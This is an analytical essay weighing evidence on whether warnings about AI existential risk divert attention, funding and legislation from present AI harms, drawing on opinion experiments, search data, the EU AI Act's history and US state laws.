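Even a sincere and accurate warning can do damage if it takes up time, money or staff that would otherwise have gone to helping people AI is already hurting. Critics who focus on present harms say this has happened, and risk researchers disagree. Few people on either side have tried to measure it.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the charge out formally. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he isn't a neutral judge.) Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

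1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to propose laws about future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

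The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and both are empirical. The first is that one thing causes four others. The second depends on whether attention to one kind of harm leaves less for the other, though it sounds like a matter of logic. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* borrows economists' terms for this. Someone who starts drinking more tea may buy less coffee, a substitute, but more milk, a complement.

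Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, even though they played the risks down. Companies don't always steer discussion towards the future. In 2024, Google's chief executive publicly called the biased output of the company's own image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline.

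Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. That is fair, but it mostly means the critics haven't proved causation, not that there was none. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudice from the training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this a waste of effort.

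### What headlines do to opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the second premise on individuals. The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

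Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group. If the headlines distracted people from these risks, the numbers should be negative.

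| Rating of immediate risks | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (out of 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (out of 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (out of 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction, only the +0.18 clearly passed. The −0.42 just missed, with an adjusted value of 5.1%.

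That one negative result deserves more attention than it gets in the article's title. A fall of 0.42 points is not trivial, and before the correction it looked very unlikely to be due to chance. But the third study was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. Its figures fit anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a general effect as big as the second study's is unlikely. The third study had no British participants, though, so it can't rule out that those in the second study reacted differently.

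In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

The experiments can't show the effect of three years of headlines, since each participant saw only five on one occasion. The ratings also don't show how people would divide limited attention. A participant can give both deepfakes and extinction eight out of ten, but a committee with time for only one has to choose. Participants even rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is strange if one of those risks is human extinction, and suggests that the ratings are a poor guide to priorities. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but their test of distraction uses the separate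 ratings.

Talk of extinction may not hold people's attention well enough to draw much of it away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want the public to push for AI regulation, so they had no obvious reason to understate the effect of fear.

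### Searches, grants and news

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on figures that Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, collected in late 2023 about critics who focus on present harms. After the pause letter and the extinction statement, people searched Google for Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Meredith Whittaker and similar critics about as often as before, or more often. Bender and Whittaker also gained followers on X faster than before. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

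Grunewald also estimated how searches for existential risk affected other searches, after allowing for the general rise in interest in AI. He measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a figure normally varies. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by about 0.3. For most of the other topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

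He called each piece of this evidence weak, and it is also old. ChatGPT was drawing attention to everyone who had an opinion about AI, so the critics might have gained even more followers if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might instead have gained fewer, because journalists wanted someone to rebut the talk of extinction. In that case, such talk gave the critics a bigger audience, but they had to spend part of their time responding to it.

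Foundations are still funding work on AI's present harms. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme meant to give ordinary people more say over the technology. Research on extinction risk also gets far more money than before, and O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that this money shapes what researchers study. Much of it comes from effective altruists, who try to work out where a donation does the most good. But a grant for this research takes money from work on AI's present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work, and many of these donors might have paid for malaria nets instead.

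News coverage is also hard to compare, because a topic's share of AI stories can fall while the number of stories about it rises. The Hertie School describes research that found a surge in articles about AI in 2023. Suppose a newspaper used to run 100 stories a year about AI, five of them about extinction, and now runs 400, 60 of them about extinction. Stories about other AI topics have fallen from 95% to 85% of the total, but their number has risen from 95 to 340. A critic could cite the fall in share, and a risk researcher could cite the rise in number.

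More recent studies suggest that extinction never dominated the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted coverage in 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Societal risks ranked first, existential risks fifth and environmental risks last. Bender accuses the companies of distracting people from environmental destruction, but the ranking can't show that talk of extinction pushed environmental risks into last place. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a similar study, found that journalists concentrate on tangible harms more than researchers do.

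*Inteligencia artificial en el debate público*, a Spanish study of digital media, sides with the critics. It concludes that some company representatives may be promoting talk of existential risk for their own benefit and diverting attention from immediate risks. But this conclusion is an interpretation of what people said in the press, and it can't show what journalists would have written about otherwise. None of these studies covers September 2026, when talk of extinction became much more prominent.

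### Who weakened the AI Act?

Diverting attention from present harms would matter most in lawmaking. AlgorithmWatch's Kayser-Bril suggests that the warnings of 2023 led Ursula von der Leyen to push for a weaker AI Act within months of her speech about extinction. The Act went through several versions, so readers can check when it was weakened and who wanted the changes.

- **April 2021.** The European Commission proposed strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, policing and deciding who gets credit.
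- **December 2022.** National governments agreed on a version that exempted a system in those fields if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The pause letter was still three months away.
- **June 2023.** Two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament voted for a tougher version. It banned live face recognition in public places and added duties for the large models behind products like ChatGPT.
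- **November 2023.** France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for those models with codes of conduct.
- **December 2023.** Negotiators agreed on duties for all general-purpose models, with further duties for the most powerful. They kept a form of the exemption for high-risk uses and let the police use live face recognition in some cases.

Parliament's committees had drafted most of the June text before the extinction statement came out, so the vote doesn't show that the warnings made the Act stronger. But the warnings seem unlikely to have weakened it. The exemption for high-risk uses came before the statement. Governments wanted the exceptions on face recognition for cases such as terrorism and kidnapping. France and Germany were worried about their own AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and wanted to soften the rules for powerful models. The Future of Life Institute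 had been lobbying since 2021 to bring such models under the Act.

Kayser-Bril could make a better case by pointing to how the negotiators used their time. They spent much of that autumn arguing about general-purpose models, which left less time for hiring software or face recognition. This would be real displacement, but ChatGPT would have put these models on the agenda even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

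Von der Leyen's Commission did propose weakening the Act in November 2025, more than two years after her speech. The resulting law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Companies that use AI for hiring or credit had been due to meet the high-risk duties that August, but now have until December 2027. Makers of products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still took effect in August 2026 as planned.

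This looks like the pattern the critics predict, since the rules for the most powerful models arrived on time while someone who loses a job to biased software has to wait another sixteen months for protection. But the Commission justified the delay by saying that technical standards weren't ready and that businesses needed relief, not that extinction was more urgent. From December 2026, the same law also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse. Europe agreed to that ban within seven months of the Grok scandal, so a present harm can still get legislators' attention quickly.

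If warnings about extinction take attention from present harms, protection from those harms should improve when governments lose interest in extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) notes that policymakers moved away from the subject at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and approves of the shift because resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent. (Meta is one of Brookings' donors, though Brookings says that donors don't influence its findings.) Yet on the day the summit ended, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people injured by AI sue for compensation, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. One withdrawn directive doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that a government eager to compete in AI may lose interest in both kinds of harm at once.

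### What American states passed

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, and signed several bills on deepfakes. He objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. The following year he signed a milder bill on catastrophic risk. Because California has passed laws on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk, it is a good place to check whether attention to future harms takes attention from present ones.

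| Subject | State and measure | What it does, or would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | California, SB 53 | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Signed, September 2025 |
| Catastrophic risk | New York, RAISE Act | Imposes similar duties | Signed, December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Children | California, SB 243 | Makes companion chatbots follow a protocol when users mention suicide | Signed, October 2025 |
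| Children | California, AB 1064 | Would have kept many companion chatbots away from children | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| Deepfakes | California, AB 621 | Makes it easier to sue over sexual deepfakes | Signed, October 2025 |
| Workers | California, SB 7 | Would have stopped employers relying only on software to sack people | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| Workers | Illinois, HB 3773 | Forbids employers to use AI that discriminates | Signed in 2024; took effect in January 2026 |

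US lawmakers don't seem to have neglected present harms. By the summer of 2025, 38 states had adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Neither California nor New York had yet enacted anything on catastrophic risk. Nearly every state now has a law on deepfakes, and the federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

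Workers have done worse than children or the targets of deepfakes. Employers of every kind opposed SB 7, and Newsom said that its restrictions were too broad. Signing SB 53 may also have left him unwilling to annoy technology companies again, since a governor who wants to stay on good terms with an industry can sign only so many bills that it dislikes. But Colorado, which had no catastrophic-risk law to compete for support, also postponed its law against discrimination by algorithms in 2025, after businesses complained about the cost.

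The two kinds of law have also faced the same opponents. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. It would have threatened laws on chatbots for children as well as laws on catastrophic risk, and campaigners for both fought it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Trump tried again that December with an executive order, which asked for a national law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. He evidently found present harms to children harder to disregard than catastrophic risk.

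This record is evidence against the claim that warnings about future AI have stopped legislators from acting on present harms. It doesn't show that the laws are good, and legislators might have passed more of them without the warnings.

### Displacement inside institutions

The critics' best answer is that institutions can change their priorities even when public opinion doesn't change. For example, after a year of headlines about superintelligence, a minister might tell a regulator with forty staff to test models for dangerous abilities. The regulator might then hire machine-learning engineers as its discrimination lawyers leave. Surveys would still find that people care more about discrimination, but nobody at the regulator would know how to investigate it. Freire and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle questions about funding, expertise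 and regulators' attention.

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and found 14 kinds of harm and risk, ranging from discrimination and misinformation to environmental damage. They argue that the most influential international meetings, including Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, gave priority to speculative catastrophes instead, and they call the result a "visibility gap". Some harms are also hard to see because they are spread thinly. A small but growing harm to the climate, for example, can affect billions of people without an identifiable victim.

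Their review covered what researchers had written about, but not what the summit's delegates discussed or how governments divided their money. Grunewald's tally of the summit's four roundtables on risk helps a little. Three dealt with subjects connected to existential risk and one with democracy, rights and fairness, which he accepted as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said beforehand that other international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies get comparable money and political support.

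The British government's later decisions fit the critics' account better than anything in the legislative record. In 2023 it gave £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. One of the best-funded public bodies studying AI therefore now leaves out some of the harms the critics care most about. However, it isn't clear that ministers would have spent that money on studying bias without the warnings about future AI.

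The choice of experts may have shifted as well. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out that Yoshua Bengio was chosen to chair one of the groups writing the European code of practice for general-purpose models. They also say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to technology investors helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, but this is hard to believe, because Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

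Governments can also push aside work on present harms for reasons unrelated to extinction. Most of the researchers who described the visibility gap worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. In July 2025 the technology secretary told the institute to concentrate on defence and national security.

Public bodies could make displacement easier to detect by publishing how many staff and how much money they assign to each kind of harm, going back to before 2023. If a regulator's discrimination team shrank while its total budget grew, and officials gave extinction as the reason in internal memos, that would be strong evidence of displacement. Researchers could also count committee hearings and witnesses. Legislatures publish their witness lists, so it would be easy to check the AI Now Institute's complaint that nurses and parents have lost their place in the debate.

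Another method would be to compare states. Suppose that 20% of bills on present harms used to pass in every state. The figure then rises to 22% in states that take up catastrophic risk and to 30% in the others. The eight-point difference would suggest that taking up catastrophic risk kept some bills on present harms from passing, even though the pass rate rose in both groups. Researchers would have to choose the states carefully, because a legislature that debates catastrophic risk probably also has more AI companies lobbying it, which could also explain the difference.

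Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could be repeated with legislators' aides or grant-makers, who would read the same headlines and then divide a fixed budget between AI harms and unrelated needs such as roads. If those who had read about extinction gave less than the others to preventing wrongful arrests, that would support the critics' claim that such warnings take attention from present harms. It would not support the claim if they only took money from the unrelated needs.
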